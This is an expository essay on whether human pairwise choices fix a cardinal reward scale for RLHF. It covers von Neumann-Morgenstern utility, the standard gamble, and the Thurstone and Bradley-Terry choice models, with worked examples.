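# Cardinal utility and reward learning from human choices: when comparisons fix the size of a preference

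## Utility scales, lotteries and learned reward functions

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for the outcomes the person prefers. Engineers who train AI systems use a similar function, called a reward function, to score a system's possible outputs. Nobody can write a chatbot's reward function by hand, so developers usually learn it from people's choices. They show someone two outputs, record which one the person chooses, repeat this many thousands of times, and fit a network whose scores account for the choices. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs with a high average score.

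An average depends on how far apart the scores are, but a single choice between two outputs shows only which one the person prefers. Economists have long disputed whether choices can ever reveal more than a ranking, and the answer determines whether averaging a learned reward is justified.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

Suppose a person likes soup better than porridge, and curry better than soup. The numbers 0, 4 and 9 represent that ranking. Doubling each number and adding 10 gives 10, 18 and 28, while taking the square roots of the original numbers gives 0, 2 and 3. All three lists put the meals in the same order, so any of them is enough to predict what the person will pick from a menu.

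The lists stop being interchangeable once chance comes in. In decision theory a lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Take an even chance of porridge or curry, and compare its average with the number for soup:

| Porridge, soup, curry | Step from porridge to soup, as a share of the step from porridge to curry | Average of the lottery | Higher number |
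|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 9 | 4/9, about 0.44 | 4.5 | Lottery |
| 10, 18, 28 | 8/18, about 0.44 | 19 | Lottery |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2/3, about 0.67 | 1.5 | Soup |

Doubling and adding 10 is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every number by a positive constant *a* and then adds a constant *b*. Ratios of differences stay the same because *b* cancels when one number is subtracted from another, and *a* cancels when one difference is divided by another. Comparisons of averages also stay the same, because the average of *au* + *b* is *a* times the average of *u*, plus *b*. The square root also preserves the order of the numbers, but it compresses the top of the scale more than the bottom, which here reverses the decision. In general, a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise has a higher average than the middle outcome exactly when *p* exceeds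 the share in the second column.

An ordinal utility function represents only a ranking, so any increasing transformation of it represents the same ranking. A cardinal utility function is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, so any two versions of it differ by a positive affine transformation, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

Early economists mostly treated utility as a measurable quantity. They derived the theory of consumer demand from assumptions such as diminishing marginal utility (each further unit of a good adds less than the last), which make sense only if differences in utility have sizes. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount how Vilfredo Pareto and later John Hicks did without such assumptions. A ranking of baskets of goods was enough to derive everything in demand theory that was worth keeping. Hicks wrote in 1939 that "we start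 off from the indifference map alone; nothing more can be allowed". An indifference map is a chart showing which baskets a consumer ranks as equal.

Baccelli and Mongin divide the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three tenets:

1. Utility functions only represent preferences; they have no meaning of their own.
2. Preferences are only a disposition to put options in order.
3. Choices inform an observer only about that order.

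The division matters because people often treat the first two tenets as one. If utility merely represents preferences, it must be ordinal only if preferences contain nothing but an order. Someone who thinks that preferences also have strengths can agree that utility is a mere representation and still want a cardinal function to represent those strengths. The third tenet makes the separate claim that such strengths don't show up in choices, even if introspection reveals them. Pareto noticed that a consumer might be able to tell whether moving from one basket to another brings a greater gain in satisfaction than moving from a third to a fourth, but he set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science.

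### What it means to identify a utility function

Claims that some kind of data "fixes" a utility scale are claims about identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's uses in econometrics, calls a quantity identified if, given the model, what one could learn from unlimited data determines it uniquely. If two utility functions predict the same data, collecting more of that data will never tell them apart. Lewbel gives an example from demand theory. Under suitable conditions, a shopper's purchases at different prices reveal the indifference curves but not the utility level of each curve, so they identify utility ordinally and not cardinally.

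The words "given the model" matter in this definition because what the data can determine depends on what the model assumes. Lewbel considers models in which the average of some outcome is an increasing function *g* of a weighted sum of measured features. If the researcher knows *g*, the data determine the weights. If *g* is unknown, one can double all the weights, redefine *g* to compensate, and leave every prediction unchanged. In reward learning, developers normally assume the shape of a similar function, the link function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of choice.

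Baccelli and Mongin argue that the theorems that yield a cardinal utility function do so only relative to a prescribed form. The form might require, for example, that the numbers rank lotteries by their average or rank steps by their difference. A different form can fit the same data with numbers that are not affine transformations of the first set. They call a function that is cardinal relative to a form "relatively cardinal", and every cardinal scale discussed below is cardinal in this sense.

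Most uses of a reward function also don't require it to be uniquely determined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each source of data by the transformations of the reward function that would leave the data unchanged, and each use of the reward by the transformations that would leave the result unchanged. If every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, someone who compares average utilities can put the zero of the scale anywhere, but choosing between the scales 0, 4, 9 and 0, 2, 3 can change which average is higher.

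### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. It is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The classic form of RLHF has three steps.

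In a pairwise choice, an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM, in which the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. The training data consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

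To fit a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that gives a single number, the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) of answer *y* to prompt *x*. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under an assumed formula. This is usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer is more likely to be chosen the more its reward exceeds the other answer's.

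Liu and colleagues note that the data can identify only differences in reward, because only these differences enter the formula. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference answer. How one fixes it makes no substantive difference, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the system replies.

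*Maximise expected reward.* The language model now acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that strays too far tends to exploit its errors. In OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward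 model, but it derives its training rule from the same objective.

### Sure choices and averaged rewards

In the first step, annotators choose between two definite texts. They aren't asked to choose between a decent answer for certain and a gamble between an excellent answer and a useless one. But a policy that samples its answers is a lottery over answers, and the objective in the last step ranks such lotteries by their average reward.

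The usual justification for averaging utility is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from axioms about preferences between lotteries. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites it to justify maximising the expected value of a single reward function. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees a utility function that can be averaged. But the theorem obtains that function from choices between lotteries, and RLHF does not obtain its reward from such choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) briefly notes that the learned utility is a surrogate for the true reward, and that researchers tacitly assume both lead to the same optimal policy.

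Skalse and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption. If annotators never err, even infinitely many comparisons reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough in general to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Preferences between lotteries, by contrast, determine the total reward of each course of behaviour up to a positive affine transformation. Noisy comparisons can also yield cardinal information that error-free ones lack. If an annotator errs more often when two options are close in value, and does so exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes, the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues add that this result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

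Averaging over prompts raises the same problem as averaging over answers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models and three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, while the other makes small improvements on the remaining two. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, the first model is far better. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which answer won can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof assumes that each label matches the person's true ranking and that preferences between models obey axioms of the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind. It shows that rankings alone are not enough for the general task, but leaves open whether the frequency of choices could reveal the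 sizes of the preferences.

Accuracy in predicting choices kept out of training, a common check on reward models, does not reveal errors in the size of a preference. It depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so applying any increasing transformation to the rewards leaves it unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning strength of preference, therefore reports accuracy on choices for the ordinal part and the correlation between predicted and true utility differences for the cardinal part.

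### One person and three answers

A small invented case makes it possible to compare the different views of where a scale comes from. One person judges three answers to the same prompt: a bad answer A, a middling answer B and a good answer C. Offered the answers in pairs, many times over, the person chooses

- B over A 88% of the time,
- C over B 73% of the time,
- C over A 95% of the time.

The person is also indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Yet when asked to compare the improvements directly, they judge the step from A to B to be larger than the step from B to C.

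A developer who wants to serve this person must choose between two systems. One gives answer B for certain. The other gives C with probability 0.6 and A otherwise. The order of the three answers is not in dispute, so the decision turns on where B lies between A and C, and there are four answers to the question of what fixes its place:

- Choices between lotteries fix the scale, because the odds at which a person will exchange a sure outcome for a gamble determine the spacing of the outcomes.
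- Choice frequencies fix the scale, because a person picks the better of two options more reliably the further apart they are in utility.
- Direct comparisons of differences fix the scale, because the size of a preference is what a person judges when asked which of two steps is larger.
- Nothing fixes the scale, and nothing has to, because a ranking is all that preferences contain or all that the task requires.

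## The view that choices under risk fix the scale

When a policy samples its answers, using it amounts to taking a lottery over those answers, so a developer can learn which policy a person prefers by asking about lotteries. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who chooses consistently between lotteries reveals a cardinal utility function for the outcomes, as well as a ranking of the lotteries.

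Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces the idea of averaging utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people judge a gamble by its average subjective value, not by the average sum of money. On this account, a prudent person can refuse an even chance of gaining $21,000 or losing $20,000, although the average gain is $500. Bernoulli assumed that wealth has a subjective value apart from any gamble and that averaging is the right way to combine such values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed neither, and derived both the utility numbers and the averaging from preferences between lotteries.

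### The axioms and the theorem

Let L, M and N be lotteries. L ≽ M means that the person likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M means that they strictly prefer L to M, and L ~ M means that they are indifferent between them. The mixture λL + (1 − λ)M gives the person lottery L with probability λ and lottery M otherwise. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
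|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The person can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | Someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. |
| Independence | If L ≻ M and 0 < λ < 1, then λL + (1 − λ)N ≻ λM + (1 − λ)N | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. |
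| Continuity | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then αL + (1 − α)N ≻ M ≻ βL + (1 − β)N for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 | A small enough chance of N does not spoil L, and a small enough chance of L does not rescue N. |

The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some function *u* on the outcomes makes the following true for all lotteries:

L ≽ M if and only if E[*u*(L)] ≥ E[*u*(M)],

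where E[*u*(L)] is the average utility of the prizes in L, weighted by their probabilities. The uniqueness clause adds that another function *u*′ represents the same preferences in this way exactly when *u*′ = *au* + *b* for some positive *a*. This *u* is the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

The argument depends mostly on independence. Fishburn gives the usual defence of this axiom, which treats each mixture as a lottery in two stages. With probability 1 − λ, the first stage leads to N whichever mixture the person picked. The choice therefore matters only in the other branch, where one mixture offers L and the other M. Continuity has a more technical purpose, and Fishburn calls it largely "a concession to our system of real numbers".

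Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount that this omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. The original axioms compared classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries, so readers who accepted that notation had already agreed to swap any lottery for an equally good one, including inside a mixture.

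### Why independence makes utility linear in probability

In the example of the three answers, C is the best and A is the worst. Independence implies that a gamble between them gets better as the chance of C rises. With continuity, this means that for every lottery L over the three answers, there is exactly one number *f*(L) such that the person is indifferent between L and a gamble that yields C with probability *f*(L) and A otherwise.

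Now mix L and M with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The person can swap each of them for its equivalent gamble between A and C without making the mixture better or worse. (The axiom in the table concerns strict preference, but Fishburn derives the version for indifference from the axioms.) After both swaps only A and C remain as prizes, and the overall chance of C is λ*f*(L) + (1 − λ)*f*(M). Hence

*f*(λL + (1 − λ)M) = λ*f*(L) + (1 − λ)*f*(M).

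So *f* is linear in the probabilities. Any lottery L is a mixture of its prizes, so applying the equation repeatedly gives *f*(L) as the sum of each prize's probability times its *f* value. If we set *u*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for each sure outcome *x*, then *f*(L) is the expected utility of L.

This commitment is demanding. The person in the example is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. If they are offered an even chance of B or C, replacing B with its equivalent gives a ¾ chance of C (½ + ½ · ½) and a ¼ chance of A, so they must be indifferent between the original offer and this gamble. Someone who especially dislikes adding a risk of the bad answer where there was none may refuse the swap, and then no vNM utility represents their preferences. Fishburn notes that people's reasoned judgments often violate the axioms, and in systematic ways. According to *Expected utility theory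 and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017), economists measured utility from lotteries with confidence in the 1950s, but from the mid-1970s they grew sceptical of both the theory and the measurements.

For someone who does satisfy the axioms, uniqueness takes one more line. If the person is indifferent between B and a gamble with chance λ of C, any *u* that represents their preferences by averages must satisfy *u*(B) = λ*u*(C) + (1 − λ)*u*(A), and therefore

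[*u*(B) − *u*(A)] / [*u*(C) − *u*(A)] = λ.

The person's choices determine this ratio. Only the values of *u*(A) and *u*(C) remain free, and setting them amounts to choosing a zero and a unit.

### The standard gamble

The same equation supplies a way of measuring utility, the standard gamble:

1. Ask the person to rank the outcomes. Give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.
2. Offer the outcome to be measured for certain, against a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise.
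3. Raise *p* if the person takes the sure outcome and lower it if they take the gamble, until they are indifferent.
4. Record that *p* as the utility of the outcome.

In the example, A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1. The person is indifferent between B and the gamble when *p* is ½, so *u*(B) = ½. The developer's system that always gives B therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. The system that gives C with probability 0.6 and A otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the developer should choose it.

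This verdict doesn't require any numbers for utility. The person finds B as good as a 50% chance of C with A otherwise, and prefers a 60% chance of C to a 50% chance. By transitivity, they prefer the 60% gamble to B. This is the main attraction of the view. The developer has to choose between lotteries, the evidence consists of choices between lotteries, and nobody has to report how strongly they feel about anything. An ordinalist can accept every step, since the axioms use only rankings, though these rankings include lotteries as well as sure outcomes.

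With more outcomes, the developer can also check whether the person's choices fit a single scale. Suppose there is a fourth answer D, and the person is indifferent between D and an 80% chance of C with A otherwise. Then *u*(D) = 0.8, which puts D three fifths of the way from B to C, because (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The person should therefore be indifferent between D and a gamble that yields C with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. If they are indifferent at 0.75 instead, they have violated an axiom, and no single set of numbers will predict their choices by averaging.

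### From lotteries to differences

Lotteries can also compare two steps directly. Baccelli and Mongin set out the argument for four outcomes *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose a person prefers an even chance of *w* or *z* to an even chance of *y* or *x*. By the theorem,

½*u*(*w*) + ½*u*(*z*) > ½*u*(*y*) + ½*u*(*x*).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

*u*(*w*) − *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*),

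and the argument runs equally well backwards. To see why gambles should bear on steps at all, imagine that the person holds an even chance of *x* or *z* and may improve one of the two prizes. They can replace *x* with *w*, or *z* with *y*. Each improvement has the same chance of taking effect, so they choose the one that adds more utility.

Choices between gambles could put different prompts on one scale. Suppose one prompt asks for a rhyme and another asks for the dose of a drug. A developer can describe an even chance of facing either prompt and ask which the person would rather have, the better rhyme if the first comes up or the correct dose if the second does. If the developer instead ran the standard gamble separately for each prompt, the worst answer would always score 0 and the best 1, and averaging those scores would treat the gap between worst and best as equally important for both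 prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a medical correction set against two small improvements, choices across prompts could reveal that the correction matters more, which a count of wins cannot.

### Luce and Raiffa's objection

To apply the derivation to the three answers, let *w* and *z* both be B, *x* be A and *y* be C. The first lottery then gives B for certain, and the second gives an even chance of A or C. The person is indifferent between them, so the derivation implies that the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal in utility. But when asked to compare the steps directly, the person says the step from A to B is larger.

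R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa explained in 1957 why the two findings do not contradict each other. In Baccelli and Mongin's account of the argument, a difference in utility gets its meaning only from the axioms behind the utility function, and none of the vNM axioms refers to strength of preference. The algebra is valid, but it cannot add a meaning that the axioms lack. The axioms can be read as describing attitudes to risk, so the differences in utility describe those attitudes too.

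Fishburn illustrates the gap with two ways of finding a sum midway in value for a person between $0 and $100. One is to ask the person for the sum *x* at which their preference for $100 over *x* is as strong as their preference for *x* over $0. The other is to ask which sum, received for certain, is as good to them as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The person might answer $40 to the first question, and the axioms allow a different answer to the second.

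A vNM utility can reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how much they value the outcomes. In *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, Bouyssou and Vansnick describe a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. Many people, including Bouyssou and Vansnick, would take the sure sum, although the gamble is worth 750,000 francs on average. They may not value the larger prize three times as much as the smaller one, and they may also dislike the spread between winning and losing. The standard gamble would place 500,000 francs above ½ in either case, so *u* does not separate the two reasons. In the example of the three answers, the attitude to spread goes the other way. The person judges B to be more than halfway from A to C, yet accepts an even chance of A or C in exchange for it.

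The French economist Maurice Allais used this point to argue against expected utility at a conference in Paris in 1952. Allais believed that people have a measurable value function, whose differences represent their direct comparisons of steps between sure outcomes. If *u* were that function, averaging it would ignore how widely the values of a gamble's prizes scatter around their mean, and Allais thought that a rational person could care about this scatter. Bouyssou and Vansnick recount two replies. Leonard Savage, a statistician who defended expected utility, denied that such a value function exists or that anyone could determine it. Luce, Raiffa and later Fishburn answered that a vNM utility need not coincide with the value function, because it already reflects both the worth of the prizes and the person's attitude to their scatter.

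Bouyssou and Vansnick also give a condition under which the functions coincide when a person can compare steps between lotteries as well as between sure outcomes. The condition is that any even-chance mixture of two lotteries lies midway between them in strength of preference. The vNM axioms do not imply this, and the person in the example violates it. Experiments are needed to tell whether real people satisfy it.

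The second reply is enough for the developer's decision. The choice is between B for certain and a gamble, and *u* predicts what the person would choose, including the effect of their attitude to risk. A developer who overruled that choice because the step from A to B feels larger would be replacing the person's attitude to risk with another one. The objection does limit how else the developer may use the numbers. If *u*(B) is ½, the developer would still need the extra condition or some other evidence to claim that a user who gets B instead of A receives half the benefit of getting C.

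### A scale relative to a format

The uniqueness clause is limited in a different way, because the theorem starts from only a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of expected utility gives the same ranking. Baccelli and Mongin mention its square (for utilities that are never negative) and its exponential. The developer's gamble has an expected utility of 0.6, and B has 0.5. Squaring these averages gives 0.36 and 0.25, so the gamble still ranks higher.

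An exponential transformation can change even the relative spacing of the outcomes. Define *u*′ as *e* raised to the power *u*, so that A, B and C receive 1, about 1.65 and about 2.72. Since *u*′ is not an affine transformation of *u*, ranking lotteries by the ordinary average of *u*′ would misrank some of them, but ranking them by the weighted geometric mean matches the person's preferences exactly. For example, an even chance of A or C scores the square root of 1 × 2.72, which is about 1.65, the same as B. On the new scale B lies 38% of the way from A to C rather than halfway, yet with the geometric mean this scale accounts for all the person's choices between lotteries as well as the old one does.

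So vNM utility is only relatively cardinal, because it is fixed up to its zero and unit only if lotteries are ranked by an ordinary average of utilities. An absolutely cardinal utility, in Baccelli and Mongin's terms, would be fixed to the same degree without that restriction, but no theorem that starts from a ranking of lotteries can establish one. The restriction doesn't matter in reward learning, because RLHF takes an ordinary average of rewards, so the developer has already chosen the format within which lotteries fix the scale.

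Many economists missed these distinctions when the theorem appeared. Some thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had revived the measurable satisfaction of the nineteenth century, others thought they had found a new cardinal utility, and still others thought their utility was really ordinal. Bouyssou and Vansnick suggest that the shape of the curves made the first mistake easy. Economists had long drawn utility curves that flatten as wealth grows to express diminishing marginal utility, and a vNM curve flattens in the same way when a person is averse to risk. Daniel Ellsberg separated the "classic" from the "current" notion of measurable utility in 1954, and William Baumol summed up the puzzle in 1958 as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

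Economists accepted the theory gradually. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, uses letters written in 1950 to reconstruct how the economist Paul Samuelson came to accept it and how Savage, his correspondent, revised his own reasons for supporting it. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, reviewed what von Neumann and Morgenstern had written about utility because misleading statements about their theory were still appearing. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, observes that economists and philosophers have not settled whether the utility function corresponds to anything in the mind.

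### Where the probabilities come from

The standard gamble works only if the person knows the probabilities and takes them at face value. Suppose someone hears "an even chance" but acts as if the chance of C were only 40%. If they are indifferent between B and the gamble, B's utility for them is 0.4, but the developer records 0.5. The philosopher Patrick Suppes thought it very doubtful that people's psychological probabilities match the stated ones, and concluded that the vNM theory was incomplete.

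The developer could try to measure the person's probabilities first, by observing which bets they accept. But inferring a probability from a bet requires the utilities of the prizes, which are what the developer is trying to find. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, found a way out of this circle in 1926. It relies on an event E with a special property. For any outcomes *x* and *y*, the person is indifferent between getting *x* if E happens and *y* if it does not, and getting *y* if E happens and *x* if it does not. If π is the person's probability for E, their indifference means that

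π*u*(*x*) + (1 − π)*u*(*y*) = π*u*(*y*) + (1 − π)*u*(*x*),

which simplifies to (2π − 1)(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) = 0. As long as the person prefers one of the outcomes to the other, π must be ½. Nobody has had to state a probability or measure a utility. Ramsey called such events "ethically neutral". The name makes some sense, because a person who cared about E for its own sake could fail the test.

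Replacing every even chance in the derivation of differences with a bet on E now gives a utility scale. The scale can then be used to find the person's other probabilities. If they are indifferent between *z* for certain and a bet that gives *x* if some event F happens and *y* otherwise, their probability for F is [*u*(*z*) − *u*(*y*)] / [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)].

Suppes and the philosopher Donald Davidson turned Ramsey's sketch into exact theorems in 1956, for finite sets of outcomes with evenly spaced utilities. They left sure outcomes out of the comparisons because they worried that a like or dislike of gambling itself might distort a choice between a gamble and a sure thing. Every question in the standard gamble is a choice of that kind, including the one that placed B at ½.

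Ramsey's method has its own weakness. It relies on a neutral event, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that a person can have perfectly orderly preferences between bets even when no event is neutral for them. In an experiment with the psychologist Sidney Siegel, Davidson and Suppes found that people seemed to care even about whether a coin landed heads or tails, so they used a die with nonsense syllables on its faces instead.

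## The view that choice frequencies fix the scale

A person who faces the same two options many times does not always pick the same one. The person in the example picks B over A 88% of the time, but C over B only 73% of the time. If people choose more reliably when two options are further apart in utility, the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C. A formula that relates choice frequencies to differences in utility then gives the ratio between the two steps.

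Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not allow for such wavering. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list several ways to handle it. A theorist could call every deviation an error, or argue that the options were not really the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. A theorist could also count every inconsistency as indifference, but people waver so often that this would probably make them indifferent between nearly everything. Davidson and Marschak instead put choice probabilities into the axioms and used them to measure utility.

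The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from people's ability to notice small differences, for example between two weights. A saying in the field was that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people always or never notice them.

### Thurstone's model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a mechanism to explain why a person's choices between the same options change. Considering an option evokes a value that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the higher value at that moment. The values that option *a* evokes follow a normal distribution with mean *u*(*a*), the option's utility.

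He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, derive the choice probability from this mechanism. Let X(*a*) and X(*b*) be the values that two options evoke on one occasion, with standard deviations σ(*a*) and σ(*b*) and correlation ρ. The person picks *a* when X(*a*) − X(*b*) is positive. This difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*), and its variance is

*s*² = σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)² − 2ρσ(*a*)σ(*b*).

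Subtracting the mean and dividing by *s* turns the difference into a standard normal variable, so

P(*a*, *b*) = Φ([*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)] / *s*),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number.

In general, *s* differs from pair to pair. In Thurstone's simplest case, all options have the same standard deviation σ and all pairs have the same correlation ρ, so *s* is always σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Taking *s* as the unit of utility then gives P(*a*, *b*) = Φ(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)). Every calculation below depends on equal noise, although this is a strong assumption and Leonard Savage had a well-known counterexample to it.

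In the example, a frequency of 88% corresponds to a gap of 1.175 standard deviations and a frequency of 73% to a gap of 0.613. C is therefore 1.788 above A, and B lies 1.175/1.788, or about 0.66, of the way from A to C. The model also predicts that the person will pick C over A 96% of the time, which is Φ(1.788). The actual frequency is 95%.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. Give each option a positive number *v*, its strength, and let

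P(*a*, *b*) = *v*(*a*) / [*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)].

The odds that the person picks *a* rather than *b* are then *v*(*a*)/*v*(*b*), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The person in the example picks B over A at odds of 7.3 to 1 and C over B at odds of 2.7 to 1. The odds of picking C over A should be about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%, which matches the observed frequency.

Setting *v* = *e*^*u* turns the ratios into differences and gives the logistic form,

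P(*a*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−[*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]).

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing *a* over *b* is *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*). The log-odds are 2 for B over A and 1 for C over B, so B's utility is two thirds of the way from A's to C's.

With A at 0 and C at 1, B has a utility of 0.67 under Bradley-Terry and 0.66 under Thurstone. Under both models, a system that always gives B is therefore better than the developer's other system, which gives C with probability 0.6 and A otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.6. The standard gamble put B at 0.5, which makes the other system better. The same person's choices therefore support opposite decisions, depending on which choices the developer uses to set the scale.

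### Two routes to the logistic formula

R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula in 1959 from his choice axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing *a* rather than *b* are the same whatever else is on the menu. Let *v*(*a*) be the odds of *a* against a fixed reference option *r*. On a menu of *a*, *b* and *r*, the odds of *a* against *b* equal the odds of *a* against *r* divided by the odds of *b* against *r*. By the axiom, all three odds are the same as in choices between two options. The odds of *a* against *b* in a pairwise choice are therefore *v*(*a*)/*v*(*b*), as Bradley and Terry proposed.

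When the data contain only pairs, one can test the formula with a rule that He and Natenzon also credit to Luce. As long as no probability is zero, the formula holds exactly when

P(*a*, *b*) · P(*b*, *c*) · P(*c*, *a*) = P(*a*, *c*) · P(*c*, *b*) · P(*b*, *a*)

for every three options. Someone who makes each of the three choices once may go round in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. The rule requires a circle in the opposite direction to be just as likely. In the example the two probabilities are 0.12 × 0.27 × 0.95 and 0.05 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 3.1% and 3.2%, and the small gap comes from rounding. If the person picked C over A as often as Thurstone's model predicts, the probabilities would be 3.1% and 2.4%.

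The formula also follows from a mechanism like Thurstone's with a different kind of noise. Suppose each option evokes the value U(*a*) = *u*(*a*) + ε, where the ε of each option is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. This is a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws, and the probability that ε falls below *t* is exp(−*e*^−*t*). With *v* = *e*^*u* as before,

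- the probability that U(*b*) falls below *t* is exp(−*v*(*b*)*e*^−*t*);
- the density of U(*a*) at *t* is *v*(*a*)*e*^−*t* · exp(−*v*(*a*)*e*^−*t*).

The person picks *a* when U(*a*) takes some value *t* and U(*b*) falls below it. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all *t* gives

P(*a*, *b*) = ∫ *v*(*a*)*e*^−*t* · exp(−[*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)]*e*^−*t*) d*t*.

Substituting *s* = *e*^−*t* turns this into the integral of *v*(*a*) · exp(−[*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)]*s*) over all positive *s*, which is *v*(*a*)/[*v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)].

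Both models have the form P(*a*, *b*) = F(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)), where the link function F is normal in one and logistic in the other. The choice of link is an assumption about the shape of the noise.

### Where the two links disagree

To compare the links, take as the unit the gap at which a person picks the better option 75% of the time. Each link then assigns a gap to every other frequency:

| Frequency of choosing the better option | Gap under the logistic link | Gap under the normal link |
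|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

The links are almost interchangeable for choice frequencies up to about 90%. For the person in the example, it would take well over a thousand repetitions of the choice between A and C to tell a true frequency of 95% from the 96% that Thurstone's model predicts. Beyond that range, the normal link implies much smaller utility gaps for equally reliable choices, because large errors are rarer under normal noise.

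The disagreement can reverse a decision. Suppose another person picks B over A 75% of the time and C over B 99.9% of the time. B is then 14% of the way from A to C under the logistic link and 18% under the normal link. A system that gives C with probability 0.16 and A otherwise is therefore better than a guaranteed B under the logistic link and worse under the normal link. The developer could try to find the right link by repeatedly offering the person A against C. The person should pick A about once in 3,000 choices under the logistic link and once in 12,000 under the normal link, but no annotator will answer the same question that often.

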